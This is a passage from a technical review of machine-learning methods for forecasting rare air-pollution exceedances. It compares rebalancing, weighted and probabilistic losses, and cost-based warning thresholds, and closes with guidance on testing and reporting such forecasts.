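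These experiments measured how often the networks chose each label, not how well they ranked the pictures, so they don't show directly whether loss weights raise the ROC curve. They do show that loss weights may not even move a network along its curve, whereas lowering the threshold always does, however long the network was trained.

### Forecasts of concentration

A forecaster can lower the warning threshold even when a network predicts ozone in µg/m³ rather than a probability, although the lack of a probability is sometimes given as a reason to rebalance. For example, the forecaster can warn when the forecast reaches 160 instead of 180. If the uncertainty is the same every day, a higher forecast always means a higher risk, so this has the same effect as lowering a probability threshold.

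If the uncertainty varies, rebalancing can do better. Suppose ozone follows a normal distribution on each of these two days, and the network's ordinary forecast is the mean:

| | Settled weather | Changeable weather |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forecast (µg/m³) | 165 | 150 |
| Standard deviation | 5 | 25 |
| Chance of exceeding 180 | 0.1% | 11.5% |
| Forecast after training with k = 10 | 165 | 171 |

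The ordinary forecasts rank the settled day above the changeable one, even though the settled day is almost certainly safe. With a warning value of 160, the forecaster would warn on the settled day and not on the changeable one. Rebalancing reverses the order because it raises the forecast most on days with a real chance of an exceedance. This raises the ROC curve for exceedances without better features. A probability network trained on ordinary data would also rank the days correctly, so rebalancing has this advantage only over an ordinary concentration forecast.

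This may help explain why SMOTE produced 6 more hits and 23 fewer false alarms than lowering the limit did in Germany, where the random forests also forecast concentrations.

### What the forecasting studies compared

The German result is a rare case where the published counts are enough to compare two remedies at the same number of false alarms. The forest with the lowered warning threshold had more false alarms than the SMOTE forest. Raising its threshold until the false alarms matched could only have reduced its hits, so SMOTE would have kept its lead. However, the lead is small, and the test used random splits and a single setting for each method.

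Among the ozone studies, Tsai and colleagues' study in Taiwan has the most complete comparison because it covers the whole ROC curves. The curves were similar whether the errors were weighted or the threshold was moved. In Orléans, there were only seven exceedances, too few for a useful comparison.

The heatwave and solar flare studies are harder to interpret because they compared ordinary and rebalanced training using scores that depend on the threshold. Some of the improvement for flares could still be a real gain in ranking, because the flare model was a support vector machine, the type of model that improved most in Carriero and colleagues' simulations.

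## Can a network forecast extremes without a rebalanced training set?

A network can forecast extremes without a rebalanced training set in two main ways. The forecaster can use a loss that weights errors on high values more heavily, or train the network to forecast the whole distribution of outcomes and calculate the probability of exceeding a threshold from it. Many of these weighted losses are another form of rebalancing and add false alarms in the same way. Forecasting the whole distribution avoids inflated probabilities, but the forecast can be well calibrated overall and still be wrong about extremes.

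### Losses that grow with the concentration

A loss can depend on the concentration itself instead of giving every exceedance the same weight. In *A New Back-Propagation Algorithm for Modelling Air Quality Time Series*, Nunnari and Cannavó (2005) tried five altered losses on ozone at Melilli, in an industrial part of Sicily. A small network forecast the next day's highest hourly value from afternoon ozone, temperature and wind. They trained it ten times with each loss, holding back a different block of data for testing each time.

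In this table, y is the measured ozone, c is the forecast and M is the average ozone. The counts follow from the published hit rates and false alarm ratios.

| Loss for one day | Hits per 100 exceedances | False alarms per 100 exceedances | Extra false alarms per extra hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (c − y)² | 61 | 27 | – |
| (c − y)², doubled if y > 180 | 70 | 48 | 2.3 |
| (c − y)² × [(y − M)² + (c − M)²] | 78 | 62 | 2.0 |
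| exp[−(c − 180)(y − 180)(c − y)²] | 84 | 77 | 2.2 |
| (c − y)² × (y − M)² | 91 | 123 | 3.2 |
| (c − y)² × exp[−(c/180 − 1)(y/180 − 1)] | 57 | 19 | – |

The last loss penalises false alarms as well as misses, which may be why it reduced both hits and false alarms. None of the five clearly improved the critical success index, which was 0.48 with ordinary squared error and between 0.41 and 0.48 with the others. Nunnari and Cannavó preferred simple doubling because it kept the false alarm ratio near 40%. They did not test a lower warning threshold on the ordinary network.

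The published scores may also understate the false alarms. They imply test sets of about 320 days with 64 to 80 exceedances each, but Melilli had only 25 to 32 exceedances a year in the study period. With fewer exceedances and more ordinary days, there would be more false alarms for each hit.

The loss with the most hits shows how such weights distort a forecast. If ozone on a given day is normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation s, the best forecast under (c − y)² × (y − M)² is

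forecast = m + 2s²(m − M) ÷ [s² + (m − M)²]

In the ozone example, where M is 110 and s is 15, the forecast for the day centred on 160 µg/m³ rises to 168, and a clean day's forecast falls from 80 to 68. This loss exaggerates departures from the average in both directions, as balancing the whole range of concentrations does.

Elsewhere the gains from such losses have been small or hard to interpret. *AirCast* (2025) reports that a loss designed for skewed pollution data cut typical errors for particulate matter by 3% to 4%, but a lower average error does not necessarily mean that more exceedances were detected. *A Study on Monthly Marine Heatwave Forecasts in New Zealand* (2025) finds that giving large values more weight slightly improved the critical success index, but advises against it for forecasts several months ahead. *Learning Response-Statistic Shifts and Parametric Roll Episodes from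 Wave--Vessel Time Series* (2026) describes the same trade-off for ships in heavy seas, where losses that emphasize large motions reduce average accuracy somewhat.

### Focal loss

Focal loss is for networks that output a probability, q. It shrinks the loss on cases that the network already gets right:

- if the event happens, loss = −(1 − q)^γ log q
- if it does not, loss = −q^γ log(1 − q)

With γ = 0, the focal loss is the same as cross-entropy. With γ = 2, an ordinary day with a forecast of 5% contributes 1/400 of its cross-entropy loss, while an exceedance with the same forecast contributes 90%. The thousands of ordinary days that are easy to forecast therefore have little influence on training.

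However, a network trained with focal loss does not learn the true probabilities. Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020), in *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation*, proved that for yes-or-no events, focal loss pulls forecasts towards 50%. By their formula, with γ = 2, a true risk of 2% becomes a forecast of 19%, and 9% becomes about 30%. A risk of 50% is unchanged, so at a threshold of 0.5 an ideal network would issue the same warnings whether it was trained with focal loss or cross-entropy. The forecaster would still have to lower the threshold to catch more events.

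The true probability can be recovered without further training:

p = h(q) ÷ [h(q) + h(1 − q)], where h(v) = v ÷ [(1 − v)^γ − γ(1 − v)^(γ−1) v log v]

This correction improved calibration in most of the team's image-recognition tests. It made calibration worse for some large networks with limited data, probably because the pull towards 50% had been offsetting those networks' overconfidence.

### Quantile loss

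Quantile loss charges different prices for forecasts that are too low and too high. For a chosen level a between 0 and 1,

- if ozone is above the forecast, loss = a(y − c)
- if it is below, loss = (1 − a)(c − y)

The expected loss is smallest when ozone has a probability a of staying below the forecast. In the ozone example, a = 0.9 gives a forecast of 179 µg/m³ and a = 0.95 gives 185.

Warning whenever the 90% quantile passes 180 means warning whenever the risk of exceeding 180 is above 10%. More generally, an ideal network trained for the quantile a = k/(1 + k) gives the same warnings as a probability network rebalanced by a factor k. The quantile forecast does not distort the probabilities, though, because a 95% quantile of 185 means that ozone has a 5% chance of exceeding 185. It misleads only users who mistake it for the expected value.

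In *FuXi-Air*, Geng, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained a network with quantile loss because they wanted to capture the risk of high pollution and measure uncertainty. The network forecasts six pollutants up to 72 hours ahead in Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen. They scored it with a correlation and four kinds of average error, not with hits and false alarms.

### Extreme value theory and SynCast

Extreme value theory supplies a formula for the upper tail. For most common distributions, the amounts by which values pass a high level t roughly follow a generalised Pareto distribution:

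P(ozone > t + x, given ozone > t) = (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale and ξ sets how heavy the tail is. A network can output both, together with the probability r of passing t, and train on

- days below t: loss = −log(1 − r)
- days above t: loss = −log r + log σ + (1 + 1/ξ) log(1 + ξx/σ)

This does not inflate the probabilities, because every day keeps its natural weight. The level t can also be lower than the exceedance limit. In the 1,000-day record used earlier for histogram equalisation, 80 days exceeded 140 µg/m³ and 20 exceeded 180, so setting t at 140 gives the network four times as many days to learn the tail from.

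Abeysinghe and colleagues write that extreme value theory guided SynCast, but neither of its two training losses uses the theory. The basic network's loss is 0.5e² when e, the error in the logarithm of the concentration, is smaller in size than a fixed cut-off δ, and δ(|e| − 0.5δ) when it is larger. The team relies on the second stage for extremes.

That stage is a diffusion model. During training, the computer adds random noise to a real pollution map, and the network learns to estimate the noise, using the basic forecast as a guide. Its loss is the squared error of that estimate. To make a forecast, the network starts from noise and removes it step by step. It was trained on reanalyses (reconstructions of past weather and pollution) covering 2003 to 2017.

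The team measured detection with the symmetric extremal dependence index (SEDI), which combines the hit rate H and the false alarm rate F:

SEDI = ln[F(1 − H) ÷ (H(1 − F))] ÷ ln[F(1 − F) × H(1 − H)]

A perfect forecaster scores 1 and one without skill scores 0. For PM2.5 a day ahead, with the top 10% of values as events, the results were:

| Score | Basic network | With diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error (µg/m³) | 5.66 | 5.59 |
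| Relative quantile error | −0.0024 | −0.0019 |
| SEDI | 0.698 | 0.716 |

The gains are modest. If the number of warnings equalled the number of events, the rise in SEDI would correspond to an increase in the hit rate from 54% to 56%. The paper gives no counts of hits or false alarms. It also defines the relative quantile error inconsistently, once with the 90th to 99.99th percentiles and once with the three quartiles. The quartile version would hardly measure extremes.

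SynCast applies the diffusion stage only where the basic forecast is well above normal for the region. This stage can therefore sharpen a peak the basic network underestimated, but it cannot recover one the network missed completely.

### Forecasting the whole distribution

The simplest way to forecast a distribution is to have the network output both a mean m and a standard deviation s, and train it on

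loss = log s + (y − m)² ÷ (2s²)

If s is the same every day, this is equivalent to squared error. If s can vary, the network also has to learn which days are uncertain. The probability of exceeding the limit is then the area under the normal curve above it. A network that learned m and s correctly would give the settled and changeable days compared earlier probabilities of 0.1% and 11.5%, so it would rank them correctly without rebalancing.

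Dorling, Foxall and colleagues, in *Maximum likelihood cost functions for neural network models of air quality data* (*Atmospheric Environment*, 2003), compared this loss with squared error and a logistic loss for daily ozone in Berlin. Among the nonlinear networks, the one that forecast a varying uncertainty performed best, although nonlinear networks improved little on linear ones. Dorling and colleagues emphasized its flexibility more than its performance, since the same forecast can serve users who most want to catch exceedances and those who most want to avoid false alarms.

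Ozone need not follow a normal curve. A more general loss is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). If P(z) is the forecast probability that ozone will be at or below z, then

CRPS = ∫ [P(z) − 1(y ≤ z)]² dz

The term 1(y ≤ z) is 1 if the measured ozone is at or below z and 0 otherwise. The score amounts to the sum of the Brier scores for every possible exceedance limit. To stress extremes, a forecaster can multiply the terms for limits above some level by 1 + g, where g is positive. This gives extra weight to the high limits, not to the days that exceeded them. Every day keeps its natural frequency, so the true probabilities still give the best expected score.

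An ideal network would learn the same forecasts with or without this weight, but real networks are trained on limited data and sometimes use the wrong shape for the distribution. In *Improving probabilistic forecasts of extreme wind speeds by training statistical post-processing models*, Wessel (2024) found that the weighted score improved forecasts of extreme winds, but with a trade-off that pooling forecasts could reduce.

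*Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues, 2025) tested neural networks at 124 British weather stations. It defined extreme events as wind speeds above 12.5 metres per second, about the top 2.5%. A forecaster is calibrated for such events if they occur as often as forecast and their strength, when they occur, matches the forecast distribution.

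The team trained one type of network 100 times with ordinary CRPS, changing only the random elements of training. All 100 versions had similar overall accuracy and calibration, but their calibration for extremes ranged from fairly good to very poor. Adding the weighted score reduced the average miscalibration for extremes by 49% and made overall CRPS only 0.1% worse. The score for high winds improved by just 0.3%, so the probabilities became more reliable but the forecasts did not become much more accurate.

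Directly penalising miscalibration of extremes was riskier. In a simpler statistical model, it reduced that miscalibration by 65% but nearly tripled overall miscalibration, which had been small.

### An ensemble for the whole world

Foehn, the model built by Kheder and colleagues, represents the distribution of PM2.5 with a set of maps. In training, the computer mixes a map of random noise, x₀, with a real pollution map, x₁, in a random proportion u:

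x = (1 − u)x₀ + u·x₁

The network learns to predict the direction from noise to map, x₁ − x₀, from the mixture, the current pollution and the forecast weather. To make a forecast, it starts with new noise and follows its predicted directions in four steps. The loss is a squared error, but the maps stay sharp because different noise leads to different maps. In the two-town example, some maps would show the plume over one town and some over the other.

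This method, called flow matching, produced maps that were too similar. On data from 2021, the spread of the maps one day ahead was only 0.51 times the typical error of their average, when the two should be about equal. Kheder and colleagues therefore continued training with CRPS as well. For two maps with values a and b at the same place, the added loss is

½|a − y| + ½|b − y| − ½|a − b|

The last term rewards differences between the maps. The ratio rose to 0.92, and in the test year, 2022, it was between 0.96 and 0.99 at every lead time. This is good overall calibration, but the team measured it over all days combined and against the same satellite-based estimates that Foehn was trained on. A model can pass such a check and still be miscalibrated for extremes, as the British wind forecasts show.

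To test detection, Kheder and colleagues counted a day as extreme if it passed the local 99th percentile for 2017 to 2020. Over land, Foehn detected these days as well four days ahead as the operational CAMS forecast did one day ahead. At measurement stations, with limits taken from the satellite-based estimates, the SEDI scores were:

| Forecast | One day ahead | Four days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Foehn | 0.45 | 0.34 |
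| CAMS | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Aurora | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Start-day measurement, repeated | 0.73 | 0.47 |

At sites with a station, repeating the latest measurement beat all three models. Foehn's lead also depended on how the team defined an extreme. When the threshold was each station's own 99th percentile for 2022, the three models were equal one day ahead, and from two days ahead CAMS (0.45) and Aurora (0.48) did better than Foehn (0.35). Foehn's scores all use the average of its maps, so they do not measure how well warnings based on its probabilities would perform.

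Kheder and colleagues say that Foehn raised fewer false alarms than CAMS and Aurora, but they give no false alarm rate or ratio. In their wildfire example, Foehn's forecast five days ahead gave at least a one in four chance of exceeding 25 µg/m³ to 94% of the area where smoke later did exceed it. But the zone where it forecast a likely exceedance was five times as large as the area affected. If both figures use the same cut-off, about four fifths of that zone was a false alarm.

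### Extra requirements and missing events

Rebalancing the training data for a yes-or-no network requires only a label for each day. Quantile losses, CRPS and the generalised Pareto loss need the measured concentrations, and weighted scores also need a value for g, which Wessel and colleagues could choose only by experiment. Focal loss works with labels, but its output needs correcting before it can be used as a probability.

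An ensemble also needs enough maps. Foehn used four for most of its scores. With four maps, even a perfect model would show no exceedance in any of them 69% of the time on days with a true risk of 9%. With 16 maps, this would happen 22% of the time. Foehn's kilometre-scale starting maps are also not yet available in real time, so all of its forecasts at that scale were retrospective.

Loss weights can't help with a kind of event that never appears in the training data, because there is no error to multiply. A forecast distribution can still give such an event a probability, but it depends heavily on the assumed tail. Suppose the record with 80 days above 140 µg/m³ and 20 above 180 has none above 260. Generalised Pareto curves with ξ = −0.2, 0 and 0.2 can all match the first two counts exactly, but they imply that ozone passes 260 on about one day in 8,000, one in 800 and one in 360, respectively.

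Even the right curve would show only how often such days occur overall. To issue a warning, the forecaster also needs to know which weather would bring one, and that has to come from physical knowledge or simulations like the 1,000 model years in the French heatwave study.

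## How should the amount of rebalancing and the warning threshold be chosen and tested?

The warning threshold should follow from the cost of acting on a warning and the loss that acting prevents. The rebalancing factor k is a training setting, and it should be raised above 1 only if that improves the forecasts at the chosen threshold. To test this, the forecaster needs data that have the natural base rate and come from periods not used to train the network.

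### Start with costs

Suppose that acting on a warning costs C, whether or not the event follows, and prevents a loss L when it does. If the event has a probability p, acting costs C and not acting costs pL on average, so acting is cheaper when

p > C/L

In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, Roulston and Smith (2004) apply this rule to Aesop's fable. They price an hour's work by six villagers at $60 and the loss of three sheep at $600. The boy should cry wolf whenever the chance of a wolf is above 10%, even though up to nine in ten of his cries might be false. L includes only the harm that acting prevents. If staying indoors avoids half the harm of an ozone episode, L is half the total harm.

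Under this rule, a forecaster who rebalances fully and keeps a cut-off of 0.5 is assuming that C/L equals the base rate, because the network then warns whenever the true risk exceeds the base rate. At a base rate of 2%, this means assuming that the preventable loss is 50 times the cost of acting. In Orléans, the assumed loss would be about 123 times the cost at the base rate of the training years but only 15 times at that of summer 2003, although an exceedance was presumably no less harmful in 2003.

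Choosing the threshold that gives the highest success index (hit rate minus false alarm rate) involves the same assumption. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) reject this practice for medicine, where a miss and a false alarm almost never do equal harm.

The 10,000-day ozone example, with 98 exceedances, shows how the best threshold changes with L. The total cost is C for every warning plus L for every miss, and the last three columns give it in units of C:

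| Warning threshold | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Cost if L = 2C | Cost if L = 10C | Cost if L = 50C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24 | 74 | 11 | 183 | 775 | 3,735 |
| 9% | 74 | 24 | 198 | 320 | 512 | 1,472 |
| 2% | 91 | 7 | 566 | 671 | 727 | 1,007 |
| Never warn | 0 | 98 | 0 | 196 | 980 | 4,900 |

Each threshold is cheapest for the users whose C/L is closest to it. For users with L = 2C, a threshold of 9% is worse than having no warnings at all. But the 9% threshold is the cheapest of the three for any L between about 5 and 23 times C, so a rough estimate of the loss is often enough. Experts may not agree on a more precise one. Van Calster and colleagues report that, for a model of ovarian tumours, clinicians from different countries chose thresholds for advanced surgery between 5% and 40%.

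A city might find it easier to limit the number of false alarms. The 10,000 days cover about 27 years, so a limit of five false alarms a year allows 137 in total. An ideal network reaches that number with a threshold of about 13% and detects about 67 of the 98 exceedances. A limit of two a year raises the threshold to about 25% and lowers the hits to about 48. Choosing a limit still involves a judgement about costs, because a threshold of 13% is right only if L is between seven and eight times C. The limits also hold only on average. With a limit of five, about one year in 15 would have nine or more false alarms even if they occurred independently, and hot summers would make such years more common.

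Minimising the average cost may not suit a user who could not survive one very bad month. *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) gives an example with 30 daily forecasts, an average of one event and C/L = 0.1. The average loss was lowest at a false alarm rate of 8%, where the forecaster catches just under half of the events. A high quantile of the total loss, which represents a bad month, was lowest at 23%, where the forecaster catches three quarters. Users who fear large losses therefore have a reason to accept more false alarms than a threshold based on C/L alone would give.

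### Different users need different forecasts

Costs can also change which forecasting system is best. Berlinghieri, Burt and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Evaluating PM2.5 Forecasts*, tested four physical models in 30 American cities. They counted how often each model correctly forecast days with PM2.5 above 35 µg/m³, and compared the models with persistence (repeating current conditions). The cost columns below follow from their counts:

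| Forecast | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Cost if L = 2C | Cost if L = 10C | Cost if L = 50C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 69 | 150 | 7 | 376 | 1,576 | 7,576 |
| CAMS (Europe) | 79 | 140 | 41 | 400 | 1,520 | 7,120 |
| GEOS-CF (NASA) | 169 | 50 | 1,928 | 2,197 | 2,597 | 4,597 |
| NAQFC (US weather agencies) | 64 | 155 | 129 | 503 | 1,743 | 7,943 |
| HRRR-Smoke (US weather agencies) | 27 | 192 | 7 | 418 | 1,954 | 9,634 |

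Berlinghieri and colleagues concluded that none of the models outperformed persistence at this task. But persistence has the lowest total cost only for the first group of users. CAMS has a slightly lower total cost when L = 10C, and GEOS-CF has by far the lowest when L = 50C, although 92% of its warnings were false. The comparison uses every forecast without adjustment. GEOS-CF warned on about ten times as many days as had an event, so raising its warning value above 35 might have removed many of its false alarms while losing a few hits.

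Ozone forecasts also show that accuracy and usefulness can differ. Garner and Thompson (2012), in *The Value of Air Quality Forecasting in the Mid-Atlantic Region*, compared NAQFC, human forecasters and persistence at 40 monitors in Washington, Virginia and Maryland. The method with the best standard scores did not necessarily save users the most. *Evaluation of NAQFC model performance in forecasting surface ozone* compares two versions of NAQFC in 2011 and finds that the less accurate one was more valuable. That version also forecast more background ozone, by at least 3.5 parts per billion on average, so it may have been more valuable because it missed fewer exceedances.

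Real values of C and L are hard to obtain. In the lecture *Forecasting Pollution*, Thompson lists free buses and curtailed activities among the costs of an ozone alert, and damage to health and tourism among the losses, but notes that financial data are rarely available. Forecasters can instead calculate the total cost for a range of C/L values, as in the tables above.

### What pollution alerts achieve

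The largest estimate of the harm that alerts prevent comes from Dai, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Significant benefits of pollution alerts for cleaner air and better health*. They studied 57 cities in northern China from 2018 to 2022, where alerts trigger factory shutdowns, traffic restrictions and construction bans. On alert days, PM2.5 was on average 38% lower than they estimate it would have been without the alert. They calculate that this reduction prevented about 54,000 premature deaths.

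To make that estimate, the team had to solve a version of the problem that rebalancing addresses. They trained their models on days without alerts, which left out the worst episodes, so the models were likely to underestimate pollution on alert days. The team scaled the estimates up by factors from the winters of 2013 to 2016, when alerts were rare. If the scaled estimates were 10% too high, the true reduction would be about 32% instead of 38%. A check on earlier winters suggested that the scaled estimates were, if anything, slightly too low.

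The benefit came from enforced emissions cuts, so it is weak evidence about alerts that only inform people. Dai and colleagues did not estimate the cost of the lost production, and they found no clear extra benefit from the most severe alerts. They also left out ozone, which is low in winter.

*Adaptation and mitigation of pollution* examines Mexico City's alert programme by comparing days just above and below the ozone level that triggers an alert. Alerts reduced emergency visits by 56% for respiratory conditions and 50% for cardiovascular ones. Ozone and traffic also fell, while online searches about protective behaviour did not rise, so cleaner air probably explains much of the benefit. Dai and colleagues also describe a Toronto study where alerts cut emergency visits for asthma by 25% but had no significant effect on deaths from heart or lung disease. In Sydney, alerts reduced cycling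 by 14% to 35%.

False alarms are harder to count when alerts lead to measures that reduce pollution. If shutdowns cut pollution by 38%, a day that would have reached 100 µg/m³ reaches only 62. With an exceedance limit of 75, a correct and useful warning would count as a false alarm, and the day would be labeled as ordinary when the network is later trained on it. Where alerts trigger strong measures, the forecaster should mark alert days in the record and check how much the results depend on them.

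### Do false alarms erode the response?

People seem to respond less when alerts follow one another. The review *Air pollution exposure* describes a study by Graff and Neidell of smog alerts in Los Angeles. The first day of an alert reduced visits to an observatory by 8% and to the zoo by 15%. When alerts continued on the following days, the reductions were 0% and 5%. The study concerns repeated alerts, not false ones, and people may also have become less willing to put off a trip for a second or third day, even if they still believed the alerts.

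Roulston and Smith worked out how a forecaster should set the warning threshold if false alarms reduce compliance, the share of warnings on which people act. The best threshold rises above C/L only if issuing fewer false alarms would persuade more people to act. If 40% of people act whatever the forecaster does, C/L is still the best threshold for them, so low compliance alone is not a reason to change it.

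In their simplest model, all forecast probabilities are equally common and compliance equals the warning threshold, so a threshold of 30% gives 30% compliance. If acting costs very little compared with the loss, the best threshold in this model is 58%, close to the 60% that the UK Met Office used for early warnings of severe weather. But forecasts of rare events seldom give high probabilities. With a more realistic mix of forecasts and users who dislike false alarms enough to justify a threshold of 60%, raising the threshold from C/L saved less than 5% of the total cost.

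The result is similar in the 10,000-day example. For users with L = 10C who always comply, warnings at a 9% threshold save 468 units compared with never warning, and warnings at a 50% threshold save 205. Raising the threshold from 9% to 50% would save more only if it made compliance at least 2.3 times as high, for example by raising it from 40% to over 91%. No air pollution study discussed here measured an effect of false alarms nearly that large.

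Roulston and Smith recommend publishing probabilities because a yes-or-no forecast contains hidden assumptions about users' costs and their tolerance of false alarms. AirQualityNews' *UK launches new local air pollution alert service* (2026) describes an opt-in service that lets people choose which places they receive alerts for. A service like this could also let them choose how probable an event must be before they receive an alert.

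### A procedure for choosing and testing

With a 15-year record, a forecaster could proceed as follows:

1. Divide the record into whole years before any resampling. For example, use years 1 to 8 for training, 9 and 10 for correcting the probabilities, 11 and 12 for comparing settings, and 13 to 15 for the final test.
2. Rebalance only the training years. The other years keep their natural base rate.
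3. Train networks with several values of k, such as 1, 3, 10 and 30, and repeat each with different random starting points.
4. Correct every network's probabilities to the natural base rate, using years 9 and 10.
5. Set the warning threshold from C/L, or from the permitted number of false alarms, and calculate each network's total cost in years 11 and 12. Keep k = 1 unless another value is better by more than the differences between repeated runs.
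6. Fix every setting, then test the chosen network once on years 13 to 15, together with the network trained with k = 1 and a persistence forecast.

How the record should be split depends on how the network will be used. If it will forecast new years at existing stations, holding back whole years for testing is enough. If it will forecast for new places, the test stations must also be new, and the test years must still lie outside the training period. Otherwise the network can learn each test day's weather from neighbouring stations, as probably happened around Berlin.

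Each value of k needs its own correction and threshold before the comparison in step 5, because a shared threshold of 0.5 would mean a different true risk for each network.

Total cost at the user's own C/L and the cross-entropy of the corrected probabilities are better scores for the comparison than F1 or the critical success index. Van Calster and colleagues applied two tests to 32 measures. The first was whether the correct probabilities receive the best expected score. The second was whether the measure either assesses statistical performance alone or properly accounts for costs. F1 was the only measure that failed both tests. The critical success index has the same problem because it always ranks forecasters in the same order as F1.

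The inverse formula needs no extra events for the correction, but it works only when rebalancing has changed the odds as the theory predicts. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers to held-back data. Isotonic regression can fit any rising curve, so it needs more events. Holding data back leaves less for training the model. Liu held back 30% of the training data to fit the correction, and the average ROC area fell from 0.867 with SMOTE alone to 0.848 with SMOTE and Platt scaling. Platt scaling does not reorder a single model's forecasts, so the smaller training set probably explains part of the fall.

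Once the probabilities are well calibrated, C/L can be used directly as the threshold. Choosing the threshold that would have minimized costs in two particular years is riskier, because one unusual heatwave can determine the choice.

If two years contain too few events for steps 4 and 5, the forecaster can hold back each of the first 12 years in turn, rebalance and train on the other 11, and pool the forecasts for the held-back years. The last three years stay untouched. Pearce and colleagues used a similar rotation in their landfill study, withholding each four-month period in turn.

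Their study also shows why the final settings must be fixed in advance. They tried 84 definitions of an odour episode and, for each, correlated the monthly frequency of episodes with measured hydrogen sulphide. The best definition gave a correlation of 0.92, the one they had fixed beforehand gave 0.85, and the median was 0.52. A forecaster who tries many values of k on the test years and reports the best will exaggerate the benefit in the same way.

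### How many events a test needs

The 95% confidence interval for the 6 hits out of 7 in Orléans is very wide because chance has a large effect on so few events. A forecaster with a true hit rate of only 42% would still catch six or more of seven events 2.5% of the time. At the upper end, a forecaster with a true rate of 99.6% would miss at least one of the seven 2.5% of the time. The interval narrows slowly as events accumulate:

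| Hits | Events | 95% interval for the hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7 | 42% to almost 100% |
| 60 | 70 | 75% to 93% |
| 600 | 700 | 83% to 88% |

Adding ordinary days to the test does not narrow this interval, because the hit rate is calculated only from events. It does make the estimate of the false alarm rate more precise. A short test can therefore show clearly that rebalancing added false alarms but leave its effect on hits unknown.

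When two networks forecast the same events, only the events that one caught and the other missed help to tell them apart. If one network caught all of these events, there must be at least six for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level. The rebalanced and plain networks in Orléans differed by only one hit.

Suppose rebalancing raises the hit rate from 70% to 80%, with 12% of all events caught only by the rebalanced network and 2% only by the ordinary one. A test would need about 110 independent events to have an 80% chance of detecting this improvement. Collecting that many at one station would take about 30 years at the event rate in the 10,000-day example.

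Adding stations gives more events but not proportionally more information, since one heatwave can affect all of them. To allow for this clustering, the forecaster can use a block bootstrap, drawing whole episodes or years at random from the test record, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the results each time to see how much they vary. This method can still understate the uncertainty when there are few blocks, and Pearce and colleagues warn that some of their intervals based on whole months are too narrow.

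### The forecaster's dilemma

It may seem sensible to judge a forecaster of extremes only on the days when extremes occurred. But this rewards forecasts that are too high. In the ozone example, where each forecast has an uncertainty of 15 µg/m³, suppose someone adds 20 to every forecast. These are the typical errors (root mean square) in µg/m³:

| Forecast | All days | Days above 180 µg/m³ |
|---|---|---|
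| Ordinary | 15 | 24 |
| Ordinary plus 20 | 25 | 13 |

The second forecast nearly halves the error on exceedance days without adding any information. It also raises the number of false alarms from 11 to 198, which a test restricted to exceedance days would not show. The high-ozone errors in the Texas study could have improved for the same reason.

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) demonstrated the effect in 10,000 simulated cases by comparing the best possible forecast with an "extremist" forecast that was always 2.5 units higher. Over all cases, the mean squared error was 0.67 for the best forecast and 6.96 for the extremist forecast. On the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist forecast had the lower error, 1.61 against 2.12.

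This happens because extreme outcomes usually combine dangerous conditions with bad luck. A forecaster can know the conditions but not the luck, so even perfect forecasts look too low when they are judged only on days with extreme outcomes. The effect is strongest when events are hard to predict. When Lerch and colleagues made the simulated outcomes highly predictable, the best forecast ranked first on the extreme cases too.

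Forecasters also have a strong incentive to warn too often when the public or the courts may blame them for failing to warn. After an earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila in 2009, a court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter over the lack of a warning. The scientists won their appeal.

Probability forecasts have the same problem if they are tested only on extreme days. On those days, the extremist also had a better continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) than the best forecast, at 0.79 against 0.96, where lower is better. A weighted CRPS that emphasises high limits but includes every day scored the best forecast far better, at 0.018 against 0.575 for the extremist. Grouping days by their forecast, as a calibration plot does, also avoids the problem.

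Even a sound weighted score may not make a small test more informative. In simulations where one of two forecasts was exactly right, Lerch and colleagues found that an ordinary logarithmic score, which weights all outcomes equally, was often better at identifying that forecast than scores that focused on extremes.

### What a report of results must contain

The *TRIPOD+AI statement*, a medical standard for reporting prediction models, has 27 main items and says that test data should represent the population in which people will use the model. *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models* points out that the standard also requires researchers to justify resampling and recalibration. *Machine learning and deep learning for predicting acute exacerbation*, a review of 13 studies of lung disease, found that the studies reported 54% of the TRIPOD+AI items on average,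 and that the handling of imbalanced data was one of the main gaps.

Van Calster and colleagues consider four results essential: the area under the ROC curve, a calibration plot, a measure of usefulness that takes costs into account, and a plot showing the forecast probabilities separately for events and non-events. *Resampling methods for class imbalance in clinical prediction models*, a plan for a review, calls for standard templates that would require researchers to state the share of events and the sampling method.

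A report on a rebalanced forecast of rare events should therefore give:

- the exceedance limit, and the numbers of cases, events and separate episodes in each part of the data
- how the forecaster split the data, and whether this came before rebalancing
- the rebalancing method, every value of k tried and how the forecaster chose among them
- how the forecaster corrected the probabilities, with a calibration plot for data at the natural base rate
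- the warning threshold and the costs or false-alarm limit behind it
- hits, misses, false alarms and correct negatives on the final test, for the rebalanced network, the same network with k = 1 and its own threshold, and persistence
- both networks' ROC curves and their total costs over a range of C/L
- confidence intervals that allow for clustering
- whether the inputs were real forecasts or measurements from the day itself, and whether warnings triggered measures that could have changed the outcome
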